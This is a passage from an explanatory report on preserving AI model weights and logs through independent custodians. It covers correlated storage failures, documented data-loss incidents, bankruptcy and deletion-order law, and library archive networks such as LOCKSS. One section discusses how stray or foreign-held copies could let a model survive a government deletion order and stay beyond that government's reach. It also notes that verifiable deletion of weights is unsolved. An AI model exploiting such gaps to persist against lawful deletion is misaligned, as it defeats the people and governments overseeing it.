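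If the surviving institution arranges a replacement within about a year, the second loss has to come during that year. Greenan and colleagues' formula for a pair gives a mean time to data loss of

1 / (2 × 0.01² × 1 year) = 5,000 years

which means a 30-year risk of about 0.6%. Replacement therefore cuts the risk to less than a tenth of what it was, whereas adding the second institution cut it to about a quarter. Copying 2 TB takes hours, but finding a new custodian for secret weights, checking its security and signing a contract could easily take a year. The window also includes the time before anyone notices the loss. If the institutions could notice and replace a lost copy within six months, the risk would fall to 0.3%.

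Two real institutions are never completely independent. They may use the same cloud provider or storage software, or be subject to the same court. Suppose a shared event has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying both copies, one tenth of each institution's own risk. Over 30 years, the chance of such an event is 1 − 0.999^30, or 3.0%, which raises the total risk of losing both copies from 0.6% to 3.5%.

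| Who holds copies | No shared risk | Shared risk of 0.01% a year | Shared risk of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| Two, with no replacement of a lost copy | 6.8% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| Two, with replacement in about a year | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Three, with replacement in about a year | 0.02% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

With a shared risk of 0.1% a year, adding a third institution lowers the total risk only from 3.5% to 3.0%, and even a hundred institutions would leave it at 3.0%. Reducing the shared risk to 0.01% a year lowers the total risk with two institutions to 0.9%. So a company that already has two custodians would probably gain more by removing what they have in common than by recruiting a third.

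Some shared events destroy only some of the copies. To account for this, *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) multiplies the rate of each shared event by the fraction of computing capacity it would destroy, then adds the result to the rate of independent failures. The paper recommends keeping those fractions small by separating things such as power supplies, cryptographic keys and the groups of machines that receive software updates together. An archive can follow the same advice by updating one custodian's storage software first and waiting before updating the next.

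Shared faults can also hide damage. Custodians often compare replicas with each other, assuming that two copies are unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026), which concerns computers repeating the same calculation, gives a formula for how often two replicas have the same error. Suppose each replica is wrong one time in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both replicas contain the same error at most one time in a million. If 10% of each replica's errors come from a fault they share, identical errors occur about one time in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Custodians of stored weights can detect these errors by comparing each replica with a checksum recorded before the fault and kept elsewhere.

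### What simulations and real failures show

In *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, Altman and Landau (2019) ran hundreds of thousands of simulations of a library that stores copies of its collection with several outside institutions. They first simulated only damage to the drives. Without regular checks, no reasonable number of copies prevented significant losses over long periods, and three copies with a yearly check did better than five without one. Five independent copies with yearly checks survived for a century across every plausible level of drive quality.

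Altman and Landau then accounted for the possibility that the institutions themselves would disappear. The same five copies lasted for 30 to 100 years only if half of the institutions were still operating after eight to ten years. Altman and Landau call it optimistic to expect every institution to be this durable, and cite reviews suggesting that half of firms disappear within a decade. At that rate, a single firm has about an 88% chance of disappearing within 30 years, compared with 26% in the illustration above. Firms often disappear through mergers, though, and the new owner may keep the files.

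More frequent checks helped here too. An institution can go out of business without telling its clients, so the library finds out only when it asks for something. These checks take little effort because Altman and Landau assume that an institution has either the whole collection or none of it, so requesting a few documents is enough to tell which. For the example file, a custodian could supply a few randomly chosen blocks each week and run the full fixity check every few months.

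Shocks that destroyed several copies at once were much harder to survive. When frequent shocks each removed two institutions, neither five nor seven copies gave enough protection with quarterly checks. When each removed three, even nine copies with monthly checks could not prevent total loss. Eight copies with weekly checks might prevent it, because the library can restore all eight before the next shock. Altman and Landau conclude that such a strategy can survive major recessions and minor wars, but their shocks never destroyed more than three institutions at a time. At least five of the eight copies therefore always survived the first shock, so the simulations could not show a floor like the one in the table.

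Two of Altman and Landau's practical findings apply directly to AI companies. Some archives check a random 10% of their files each month. If they draw a new random sample each time, about 28% of the files go a whole year without a check (0.9^12 = 0.28). That would leave large gaps in a growing archive of logs, which the archivist can avoid by checking the files in order. Altman and Landau also recommend treating encryption keys as a separate small collection, with at least four copies, monthly checks and different administrators from those who look after the encrypted files.

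Evidence from working data centres supports this. *Correlated Failures* (2021), by David Rosenthal, one of Baker's co-authors, describes a study of nearly one million solid-state drives at the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers recorded when and where drives failed, then simulated different ways of protecting the data. When the simulations used all the recorded failures, three copies had a 10.1% chance of losing some data and two copies a 59.9% chance. When they included only independent failures, the figure for three copies was zero. Drives in the same machine or rack tended to fail together, sometimes within a minute, and the repairs then competed for network capacity. Drives of the same model and age also failed together, so a custodian is safer with a mix of models and ages.

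The Alibaba percentages are the chance that a data centre loses at least one of a huge number of pieces of data, so the risk to one particular file is far lower. The study is strong evidence that real hardware failures are correlated, but because a single company ran all of the drives, it cannot show how often two separate institutions fail together.

Engineers can detect this kind of correlation from the timing of failures. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) summarises a study of large storage systems that grouped failures into a burst when each came less than 120 seconds after the one before. An isolated random failure had about an 8% chance of being counted in some burst, but only a 0.068% chance of being counted in a burst of ten or more machines. Large bursts therefore almost certainly have a shared cause, such as a failed network switch or a power cut.

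Where copies are stored can matter more than how many there are. Many data centres cut files into pieces and put three copies of each piece on randomly chosen machines. After a power cut, 0.5% to 1% of the machines may not restart. With enough pieces, some piece will probably have had all three of its copies on those machines. A technique called copyset replication puts copies only on certain fixed groups of machines, so far fewer combinations of failures can destroy every copy of a piece. According to *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023), this reduced the chance of losing data after a power cut from 99.99% to 0.15% in a cluster of 5,000 machines, and from 22.8% to 0.78% in one of Facebook's systems, with three copies of each piece both before and after. Each loss involves more data, but this is a good trade for model weights because one missing piece can make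 the whole file useless.

### How far to trust the numbers

Rosenthal has long argued that reliability estimates based on drive failures are "wildly optimistic". They leave out foreseeable events such as ransomware and solar storms, which can damage many drives at once. Only about half of storage failures come from the drives. The rest happen in the controllers, cables and software between the drives and the processor. Many drives share these parts, so one fault can affect several replicas.

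Rosenthal (2010), in *Bit Preservation*, examined a manufacturer's claim that its storage system had a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years. A mean that long is compatible with a high risk of early loss. If three systems out of ten lost data in the first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the mean would still be about 2.4 million years. Greenan and colleagues make the same criticism. The chance of loss within 30 or 50 years is more useful to an archive than the mean.

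Nobody can directly test a claim that a storage system will keep data undamaged for decades. Rosenthal set what he considered a modest goal, a 50% chance of keeping one petabyte (1,000 TB) undamaged for a century. If each bit decays independently, like a radioactive atom, each must have a 50% chance of lasting about 60 million times the age of the universe. To test this within a year, someone would have to watch a thousand such systems and would expect to find a single wrong bit in only five of them.

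The example file is 500 times smaller, but still large enough for the problem to matter. In a 2007 study at the physics laboratory CERN, about 1.2 billionths of the data written to its storage was permanently corrupt within six months, with no error message. At that rate, a 2 TB file would average 2,400 wrong bytes after six months. The study's equipment is now old. Such errors also tend to cluster, so most files would have none and a few would have many.

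Rosenthal treats the published estimates of the rate of data loss as minimums because they leave out operator error, insider abuse and attacks. Operator error alone reportedly caused three quarters of the data losses at one supercomputer centre over 20 years. Li and colleagues warn that human error can destroy data no matter how many replicas exist. Rosenthal accepts using the estimates to compare two designs, provided both estimates assume the same failure rates.

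Rosenthal advises that data is safer with more copies, more independence between them and more frequent checks. Each of these costs money, and a more expensive archive is more likely to close for lack of funds. Independence is expensive because identical systems are cheaper to buy and run than different ones. Most collections therefore have to compromise between safety and cost, but the weights of one model are so small that a frontier company could afford to store them on several different systems. The company's logs keep growing, so they are closer to the collections Rosenthal had in mind.

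α is the least well-supported number here. Baker and colleagues call their treatment of it "a vast simplification" and admit that they lacked data for several terms of their formula. Their limited evidence included a six-month study of 368 drives at the University of California, Berkeley, which found significant correlations. For example, a single power cut caused 22% of all machine restarts. That is weak evidence about two organisations in different countries. The Alibaba study is far larger, but it also covers only drives within data centres.

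Better data on whole institutions would have to come from the institutions themselves, but Baker and colleagues say that institutions typically cover up their losses. They proposed an anonymous system for reporting losses and near misses, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation incidents. Rosenthal repeated the proposal in 2010. Without such reports, an AI company choosing a second custodian cannot look up a value for α, but it can check for the shared weaknesses that Altman and Landau consider the most serious risk to any collection by asking where each custodian's servers are, which governments can give the custodian orders, and which outside companies it relies on for storage.

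## What can destroy every copy held by one institution?

An institution can keep copies of a model in three cities and still lose them all through one deleted account, one faulty update or one decision by its managers. Keeping copies far apart protects them against fires, floods and earthquakes, but does little against most other causes of loss, which affect every copy controlled by the same people, software, supplier or owner. None of the documented losses below involved a frontier model, so applying them to AI companies is an extrapolation.

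### One building and one budget

On September 26, 2025, a fire at the National Information Resources Service (NIRS), a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon, destroyed 96 computer systems, including G-Drive, the online storage where about 125,000 officials kept their working files. The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* reports that the government considered all 858 TB stored there unrecoverable because G-Drive had no backup.

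An official explained that G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The government believed that final reports had survived because officials also filed documents for approval in a separate system. The lost files were therefore mainly drafts and working papers. An AI company whose logs burned would similarly keep its published safety reports but lose the transcripts behind them.

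A copy in another city would have saved G-Drive. The government had planned to pair the Daejeon centre with a second one in Gongju, but budget problems reportedly delayed the work, according to the same newspaper's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment*. Its *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) found that none of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server elsewhere. Restoring all 709 affected systems took 95 days. *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* reports that by then parliament had approved 343.4 billion won in the next year's budget for disaster recovery and for gradually moving the ageing centre.

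All copies held by one institution depend on the same budget. Baker and colleagues consider economic failure the biggest threat to digital preservation, because digital files need continual spending on power, staff and new equipment, and survive a funding gap much less well than paper does. An AI company's logs, like G-Drive, are very large and rarely used, so they are the material most likely to go without a second copy when managers look for savings.

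One disaster can disrupt both of an institution's sites if they are too close together. The attacks of September 11, 2001 destroyed a New York data centre, and its work passed automatically to another across the river. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the backup site, which eventually could not keep running unattended. Stored weights need less attention than a running service, so a short interruption would matter less to an archive.

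### One cloud account

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, kept duplicates of its systems in two places on Google's cloud. In May 2024 Google's systems deleted both. UniSuper and Google said in a joint statement that the deletion of UniSuper's private cloud subscription had "caused deletion across both of these geographies" (UniSuper, 2024).

Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google staff set up the service with an internal tool and left one field blank. The blank field gave the service a fixed term of one year, after which everything in it would be deleted automatically. Google warns customers before deletions they request, but UniSuper had not requested this one and received no warning. Fixity checks would not have revealed the problem, because the data was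 intact until the deletion.

Neither company published how much data the deletion removed. Google described the two "geographies" as two zones within one region. The data survived because some copies were outside the deleted subscription. UniSuper credited backups with another provider for limiting the loss, but according to Google, backups in a different Google storage service in the same region also survived and helped with the recovery. The case is therefore weaker evidence that a second provider is essential than people often suggest.

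A failure that affects the whole account would affect those other services too. On May 19, 2026, an automated Google process wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software. Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but the outage lasted roughly eight hours because disks, machines and networks all needed separate repair (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Incident Report*).

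Railway also had its own machines and rented others from Amazon. These kept running, but users soon couldn't reach them because the system that directed traffic to them depended on Google. InfoQ (2026) reported that customers also couldn't retrieve their database backups during the outage. This was a loss of access rather than of data. An AI company that puts a replica with a second provider should therefore make sure that the catalogue, login system and instructions for retrieving it don't depend on the first.

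### One piece of software

Between December 14 and 16, 2021, a faulty backup program deleted about 34 million files from Kyoto University's supercomputer storage. The files totaled about 77 TB and belonged to 14 research groups (Kyoto University, *Data loss in storage*, 2021). Backups could not restore the files of four of those groups.

The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had sent out an update to a script meant to delete old log files. According to The Stack, the updated script instead deleted almost all files older than ten days. The company accepted "100% responsibility", but that could not restore research data that had no other copy.

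A second site would not have helped if it had run the same script. The script deleted files that had not been changed recently, and a finished weights file never changes, so a script like this would select it every time. The deletions went on for about 43 hours, and at their average rate the example file would have been gone in a little over an hour. A monthly fixity check would have come much too late to prevent this, but the custodian could have used it to identify which files to replace from an unaffected copy.

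### The same administrators

System administrators can usually delete or change anything in their care, and so can anyone who steals an administrator's password. In October 2023, a criminal group called Rhysida broke into the British Library's network, copied about 600 GB of files, and encrypted or destroyed many of the library's servers. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides the password.

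The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) explains that the library introduced this protection for cloud services such as email in 2020, but left out the servers on its premises because of cost and practicality. The earliest sign of the intruders was late on October 25. The monitoring system blocked some suspicious activity that night, but staff found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account. The main attack followed on October 28.

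Secure copies of all the library's digital collections survived in backups or with third parties, although staff could not confirm until December that usable backups existed. Even then, staff had nowhere to restore the backups, because the attackers had destroyed the servers and some of the old software was no longer sold or would not run on secure new machines. A lab could face the same problem with an old model if its weights survived an attack but the software for running them did not.

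Involving several institutions did not keep the British Library's collections accessible, because readers at partner libraries also lost access to the electronic publications that UK publishers must deposit by law. They did not regain access to the books and journal articles received before the attack until March 2025, according to the British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts FY 2024-25*. Digital Humanities Now's *British Library boss* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the library's interim chief executive expected its archive of the UK web to return by the summer. Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026) puts the cost of recovery at more than ten times the ransom demand.

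Using different software in different parts of the library limited the damage. One program stopped the encryption attack on laptops and desktop computers, but older software on the servers failed to stop it. Email and payroll ran on outside cloud services and continued normally. The library's new design includes backups that nobody can alter and backups that aren't connected to a network.

Disconnected copies are harder to attack remotely, but an employee with physical access can still damage them. Baker and colleagues warn that this damage may also go unnoticed for longer, because offline copies are harder to check. Storing copies at distant sites gives little protection against such damage if the same few employees have access to every site.

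### Insolvency

Insolvency puts all of a company's copies at risk because they have the same legal owner. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt several AI start-ups. That estimate is out of date for the largest companies, since the paper valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, a small fraction of its worth today. But an archive has to last for decades, and nobody can say which of today's leading labs will still be solvent in 2056.

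Under Chapter 11 of the American Bankruptcy Code, a company normally keeps operating while it reorganises its debts. Under Chapter 7, it usually closes, and a trustee sells whatever has value to pay the creditors. In either case, a court may approve a sale under section 363, which Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) describes as "free and clear" of claims and other burdens on the property if certain conditions are met. A buyer of the weights would therefore probably not have to honour the seller's public promise to preserve them.

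How a bankruptcy court would treat frontier weights is uncertain. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* calls the overlap of AI and bankruptcy law "largely uncharted" and warns that weights and training data may be hard to classify and may be impossible to transfer without licensors' or regulators' consent. Its leading example is the Chapter 7 case of the parent of Builder.ai, a company far smaller than a frontier lab.

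If a lab went bankrupt, its newest model would very likely find a buyer, since weights are among a lab's most valuable assets. Old models are in more danger. A bankruptcy trustee can abandon property that is worth little or costs too much to keep, and both might be true of a retired model. If nobody pays the storage bill, the cloud provider will eventually delete the files, even if copies are stored in several cities. A second provider gives little extra protection because the lab would be unable to pay that bill either.

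Logs raise a different problem because they may be worth money to other AI developers. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that overlooking a failed AI company's data could deprive creditors of substantial value, but that selling it to a buyer who wants to train a language model on it creates a conflict with privacy law. A court concerned about privacy might prefer deleting the logs to selling them, which would protect users but destroy the record of what the models had done.

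If an outside custodian merely stored the files as a service, the bankruptcy trustee could probably demand them back. A licence might give the custodian a stronger right to keep them. According to guidance from the American Bankruptcy Institute, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets licence holders keep many of their rights when the licensor goes bankrupt, and a sale generally cannot remove an existing licence if the holder objects. It is untested whether an archive's right to hold secret weights would count as such a licence, so any handover agreement should settle the point in advance.

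### New owners, new policies and deletion schedules

An acquisition usually leaves data intact at first. If the buyer purchases the company's shares, the company still exists and owns its files. If the buyer purchases only selected assets, any files not included in the sale stay with the seller, which may soon have no staff. In both cases, data may be lost later, when the new managers combine storage systems and decide what to keep.

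Baker and colleagues describe how an institution can lose data without anyone deleting a file. A large IT company closed a research lab and had the lab's projects copied to tape and sent to another lab in the company. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody had documented their contents. When researchers later wanted some of the data, no one could tell what was on which tape, and there was too much to index. An old model could be lost in the same way if a new owner received it as one unlabelled file among thousands of training snapshots.

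Anthropic's promise to keep its weights for "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" is also ambiguous. If a buyer merged Anthropic into itself, that lifetime might end with the merger, even if the business continued under another name.

Managers can also change a policy without a change of ownership. A public pledge is easier to withdraw than a contract that another party can enforce, and the people who made the pledge may have left. Governments do this too. Baker and colleagues cite cases in which officials altered US government websites to fit the views of the administration in power. Servers in other cities would not have preserved the earlier versions, because they would have copied the changes and spread them faster.

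Routine deletion can destroy every copy without anyone making a new decision. The photo service Ofoto deleted all of one customer's pictures because she hadn't bought anything within the required period. It had sent the warnings to an old email address. AI companies have good reasons to delete logs on a schedule, including privacy law and the cost of storage. The schedule normally applies to backups too, since a company that tells users it has deleted their conversations can't keep copies in another building. A custodian would therefore have to receive the logs before the deletion date, under an agreement that covers privacy.

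### Orders to destroy a model

Regulators have forced companies to destroy AI models. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the deletion of any algorithms that came from Facebook data Cambridge Analytica had collected illegally. In January 2021, an FTC settlement required Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to destroy within 90 days all models it had developed with illegally collected user data. The company, by then called Paravision, reported a year later that it had done so. Mintz lists three more such settlements, the latest with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid.

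Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* describes how its use has spread from models built on unlawfully collected data to other cases, and from the FTC to other authorities and private litigants. The FTC may be losing interest in it. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures" but did not rule out any option, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

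The orders so far concerned models much smaller than a frontier lab's, but similar claims could arise over the personal data or copyrighted text that these labs train on. Such an order normally covers every copy the company controls, wherever the servers are. It might not bind an independent custodian directly, but the company could hardly obey it while leaving a copy with a partner, and a court that learned of the partner could extend the order. An archive shouldn't exist to defeat lawful orders, but it can ask the court to spare the documents. Everalbum's settlement defined the material for destruction as "models or algorithms", which does not obviously include test results.

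Governments could also order a lab to delete a model they considered too dangerous, but they would have trouble confirming that the lab had obeyed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". During training, a lab runs many instances of a model on different chips and saves numerous snapshots, so copies accumulate in places nobody planned as an archive.

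Such leftover copies might help a model survive an order, but they make poor archives. They may be unlabelled, differ from the version people used, or be deleted when engineers need the space. Copies deliberately placed with another organisation would be far more useful to historians and would make the order harder to enforce. The strongest argument for an archive abroad is that it could be beyond the government's reach, though a government might forbid it for that reason.

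### A company that keeps the evidence against itself

A lab's logs and evaluation records can prove that it knew about a danger before releasing a model. If only the lab keeps them, it decides what to record, how long to keep the records and how hard to search when somebody asks. It can benefit from this without destroying anything improperly, by choosing a short retention period and giving privacy as the reason.

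Five months before the South Korean fire, the National Fire Agency decided to inspect the data centre. An official there refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to a state audit reported in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). An AI lab could give the same reason for refusing an inspection of its archive, and the security concern would often be valid.

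The same audit put the cost of the fire at 351.1 billion won, nearly six times the centre's own estimate of 59.7 billion. The higher figure includes social costs, so the gap does not by itself prove concealment. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the centre had also calculated a figure of 107 billion won, based on the price of replacing what burned. The public learned the audit's figure only because an outside body had the power to investigate. That body also found that unregistered firms had done the electrical work, without fully cutting the power, while moving batteries out of the computer rooms to reduce the risk of fire.

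United States law restrains companies from destroying evidence. A company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must suspend its normal deletion of relevant records, which lawyers call a litigation hold. If it deliberately deprives its opponent of electronic evidence, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge tell the jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

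These rules have affected AI companies. In May 2025 a judge in the copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. Its duty to keep new logs ended that September. A large company also has reasons of its own to preserve records, because they may show that it acted responsibly.

The threat of punishment probably prevents most deliberate destruction once a dispute has begun. It protects an archive much less, because a legal hold starts only when the company expects a lawsuit. If a harm takes 20 years to appear, the company may have lawfully deleted the relevant logs 19 years earlier. Opponents also can't complain about a missing record unless they know it existed.

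Punishing a company for deleting evidence doesn't restore it either. When Epic Games sued Google over its app store, the judge told the jury in 2023 it could infer that deleted employee chats would have been unfavourable to Google. Epic won, but nobody outside the conversations will ever read those chats. A legal hold also leaves the records with the same keeper, so it doesn't protect them from fires or faulty scripts.

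If another organisation held a copy, the company could no longer destroy the record on its own. The company's lawyers may advise against this, because opponents could subpoena that organisation too. But an outside copy would also protect the company from penalties for an accidental loss, since Rule 37(e) penalises a loss only if the company can't restore or replace the information from elsewhere. That protection may persuade some labs, but a lab has less reason to agree if it has a lot to hide.

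### Causes and remedies

In the table, "another site" means a second location with the same managers, cloud account and software. "Another provider" means the company rents storage from a second supplier but still controls the copy. "Another organisation" means a custodian with its own staff and funding, and a contract that prevents the company from recalling or deleting the copy at will. The entries are judgements based on the cases and legal rules above.

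| Cause | Another site | Another provider | Another organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, flood or earthquake | Yes, if far enough away | Yes, if far enough away | Yes, if far enough away |
| Mistaken or malicious administrator | No | Only if different people control it | Yes |
| Deleted or suspended cloud account | No | Yes | Yes, unless it uses the same account |
| Faulty software update | No | Yes, if the software differs | Yes, if the software differs |
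| Ransomware using a stolen password | Rarely | Yes, if the logins are separate | Yes |
| Budget cut | No | No | Yes |
| Insolvency | No | Only until the bills go unpaid | Yes, if its right to the copy survives bankruptcy |
| Acquisition or changed policy | No | No | Yes |
| Routine deletion schedule | No | No | Yes, if it receives the files in time and may lawfully keep them |
| Court-ordered destruction | No | No | Usually not for weights; perhaps for documents |
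| Government order | No | No | Only outside that government's reach |
| Company destroying evidence | No | No | Yes |

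## How do public archives keep copies apart, and what does it cost?

Libraries have more than 25 years of experience in placing digital copies with separate organisations, though mostly copies of published material rather than secrets.

### LOCKSS: libraries that check one another

Victoria Reich and David Rosenthal started LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe") at Stanford University in 1998, when academic journals were moving to the web. A library owned the paper journals it bought, but an online subscription usually gave access only as long as the library paid. Rosenthal's *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025), a talk he shared with Reich, describes their plan for many libraries to each own a copy of what was published on the web, as they had with paper.

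Each library runs a LOCKSS box, a cheap computer that downloads the journals the library subscribes to, if the publisher permits it, and keeps them indefinitely. Cheap disks fail and people rarely open these files, so the boxes find damage by comparing their copies in polls. CLOCKSS, a closed network of libraries using the same software, documents the steps:

1. A box picks a journal volume and invites a random sample of the other boxes that hold it to vote.
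2. It sends each voter a new random number, and the voter generates a second one.
3. For every file in the volume, the voter computes a checksum from the two numbers and the file together, and sends back the results.
4. The first box does the same calculation on its own files and compares the answers.
5. If one of its files is missing, differs from the consensus or no longer matches the checksum recorded at storage, the box fetches a new copy from a voter in the majority and checks that too.

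The random numbers force every box to re-read its files. Without them, a box could save the right checksum once and go on sending it after losing the file.

In a demonstration for auditors, engineers set up five boxes and damaged one file on one of them. In the next poll, the damaged copy didn't match the other four, so the box fetched a replacement from one of them, and a recount showed that all five copies matched. If the material is behind a paywall, a box sends a repair only to another box whose copy of the same material has matched its own in the past. This prevents an outsider from obtaining a journal by pretending to have a damaged copy. Custodians of secret weights would need the same precaution.

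An attacker who controlled enough boxes could try to win polls and have honest boxes replace good files with altered ones. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a protocol designed to make this slow and conspicuous. Honest boxes start polls at their own fixed pace, which an attacker can't speed up. Taking part also requires substantial computation, so an attacker needs a lot of computing power to run hundreds of fake boxes. If a poll produces neither clear agreement nor clear disagreement, the software alerts a human. In simulations, even some very powerful attackers who kept at it for years had only a small chance of doing irreparable damage before someone noticed. Attackers could still waste the boxes' time, so that polls failed and ordinary decay went unrepaired.

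Rosenthal (2013) called for at least seven copies to be confident that material was safe. The main public network then had about 150 boxes, and a typical journal volume had around 25 copies. More boxes also make it harder for an attacker to find every copy. But each additional copy of model weights is another target for thieves, so an AI company would probably want far fewer than 25.

Voting can fail when most copies suffer the same damage. If a faulty update changed a file in the same way on most boxes, a box with the correct version would lose the poll and could replace its good copy with a bad one. The checksum recorded at storage gives some protection, because the damaged files would no longer match it.

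Polling would be practical for the 2 TB example file, which a box could re-read in under three hours. Polling requires identical files, so the custodians could not each encrypt their copy with a different key. Each LOCKSS library downloads its own copy from the publisher, which lets polls catch download errors. Custodians of weights would all receive their copies from one company, and polls would not detect the error if it sent everyone the same wrong file.

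The same technology can expose attempts to rewrite a public record. The US government used to send its printed documents to more than 1,000 libraries, and had to ask the librarians if it wanted one back. Once it published documents online, it could withdraw one without anybody noticing. In 2008 a group of librarians set up a LOCKSS network for these documents to restore that safeguard. Reich considers insiders the biggest threat to digital preservation and recommends "multiple copies under multiple stewards". An AI company's safety reports would benefit from the same arrangement, and libraries could start collecting them now because most are public.

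### CLOCKSS: a dark archive shared by libraries

The largest journal publishers never liked the open LOCKSS network and eventually paid for a closed one, CLOCKSS (Controlled LOCKSS). It has run since 2008 as a dark archive, meaning that no one can access the material until a stated condition is met. Publishers and librarians share its governance equally. If a journal is no longer available anywhere else, CLOCKSS releases it free to everyone.

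In 2025 Reich counted complete copies in eleven libraries, six in the United States and one each in Scotland, Australia, Japan, Germany and Canada. CLOCKSS's *FAQs* gives 12. An older list in CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* also has 12, including libraries in Italy and Hong Kong that aren't in Reich's, so the membership has apparently changed.

After an initial period, only staff at the host library can change or administer its CLOCKSS box. CLOCKSS counts material as preserved only when every box has it and at least one poll has succeeded, according to CLOCKSS's *Ingest Pipeline*. An AI company could adopt this rule and keep its own extra copies until every custodian has confirmed theirs.

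Each box polls the others about each journal volume roughly every 100 days. With 12 boxes, one of the 12 copies is checked about every eight days. The network admits only known libraries, so it doesn't need the defences against fake boxes.

In the published results, engineers recorded more than 40,000 completed polls over 59 days, and the overwhelming majority showed complete agreement. Most of the exceptions probably involved boxes still downloading the material. But two months is far too short to observe the rare disasters that matter most to an archive.

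A better test came when the chemistry journal *Heterocycles* stopped publishing in 2023, after 50 years, and vanished from its publisher's website. Even paying subscribers lost access. In June 2024, the University of Edinburgh and Stanford each put all 106 volumes online from their CLOCKSS copies. This shows that the archive can keep a journal available after its publisher stops doing so. But its release rule would not suit a dangerous model, because a company's decision to retire the model doesn't make it safe to publish.

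### Mirrors under separate legal bodies

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, runs the Wayback Machine, the largest public collection of old web pages. It has sister organisations in Canada, Europe and Switzerland. The newest, a Swiss foundation in St. Gallen, is also working on an archive of AI models. In its announcement, the Internet Archive describes all four as independent libraries that together form a "distributed, resilient digital library", but it doesn't say how much of the main collection each one holds. Separate legal bodies can help if one goes bankrupt or a court orders it to delete something, but a foundation in another country protects only the files it has received.

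Software Heritage, a French project that collects publicly available source code, invites other institutions to run mirrors, which are full copies of its archive. ENEA, an Italian research agency, was one of the first to agree. The project identifies each piece of code by a fingerprint computed from its content, so a user can check a file from any mirror without trusting whoever runs it.

Mirrors usually copy changes from the original automatically, which keeps them current but can also spread an accidental deletion. A custodian of finished weights could avoid this by refusing all later changes. For logs, a custodian could accept new entries but refuse to alter or delete old ones.

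### Film in an Arctic mine

In July 2020 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for sharing code, deposited 21 TB of public software in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard. The data is a snapshot from February 2 of that year, stored as tiny printed dots on 186 reels of film. Piql, which makes the film, expects it to last for centuries in cold, dry conditions without electricity.

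That comes to about 113 GB per reel, so the example file would take 18 reels. The 19 TB of transcripts estimated earlier for Anthropic's search would need nearly 170 reels, almost as many as GitHub's entire deposit used.

Like other offline copies, the film is safe from remote attackers but hard to check. A missed storage payment also does less harm to a reel in a mine than to a file in the cloud. But a single vault run by one operator counts as only one replica. GitHub used the vault to supplement live copies, including some at the Internet Archive and Software Heritage.

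Rosenthal calls near-immortal storage media a "seductive but impractical idea". They prevent decay, but a fire, a flood or an insider can still destroy a single copy, so an archive needs several copies anyway. Most of the cost comes from the equipment and buildings around the medium. Some of these media are also far from practical use. One demonstration of DNA storage took 21 hours and about $10,000 of equipment to write and read back five bytes.

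### What the standards require

The National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), a group of mostly American institutions, publishes a widely used checklist for archives, with four levels. Most of the changes in version 2.1, released in March 2026, concern environmental sustainability (NDSA, 2026). According to the summary in APTrust's *Copy, Backup, Version, Replica* (2026), an institution at Level 1 keeps two complete copies in separate locations. Level 2 raises this to three, at least one of them in a separate geographic location. At Level 3, one copy is in a place with a different disaster threat and one is on a different type of storage medium. Level 4 calls for three copies in places that each have a different disaster threat, and enough variety in storage to avoid single points of failure.

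These levels mainly concern places and equipment. A company with three well-separated data centres could meet most of them on its own, although its management would arguably be a single point of failure. APTrust, a consortium of university archives, reads the checklist more strictly. It doesn't count two copies with the same vendor on the same infrastructure as independent, even if they are in different buildings. On that reading, UniSuper's duplicates in two Google zones were not independent.

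The Open Archival Information System (OAIS) is the standard model of what a digital archive does. Its third edition, ISO's *Reference model for an open archival information system (OAIS)* (2025), replaced the 2012 edition. OAIS describes an archive's responsibilities in general terms. They include storing a duplicate in a separate facility for disaster recovery and planning for the archive's own closure, but OAIS doesn't specify how many copies to keep.

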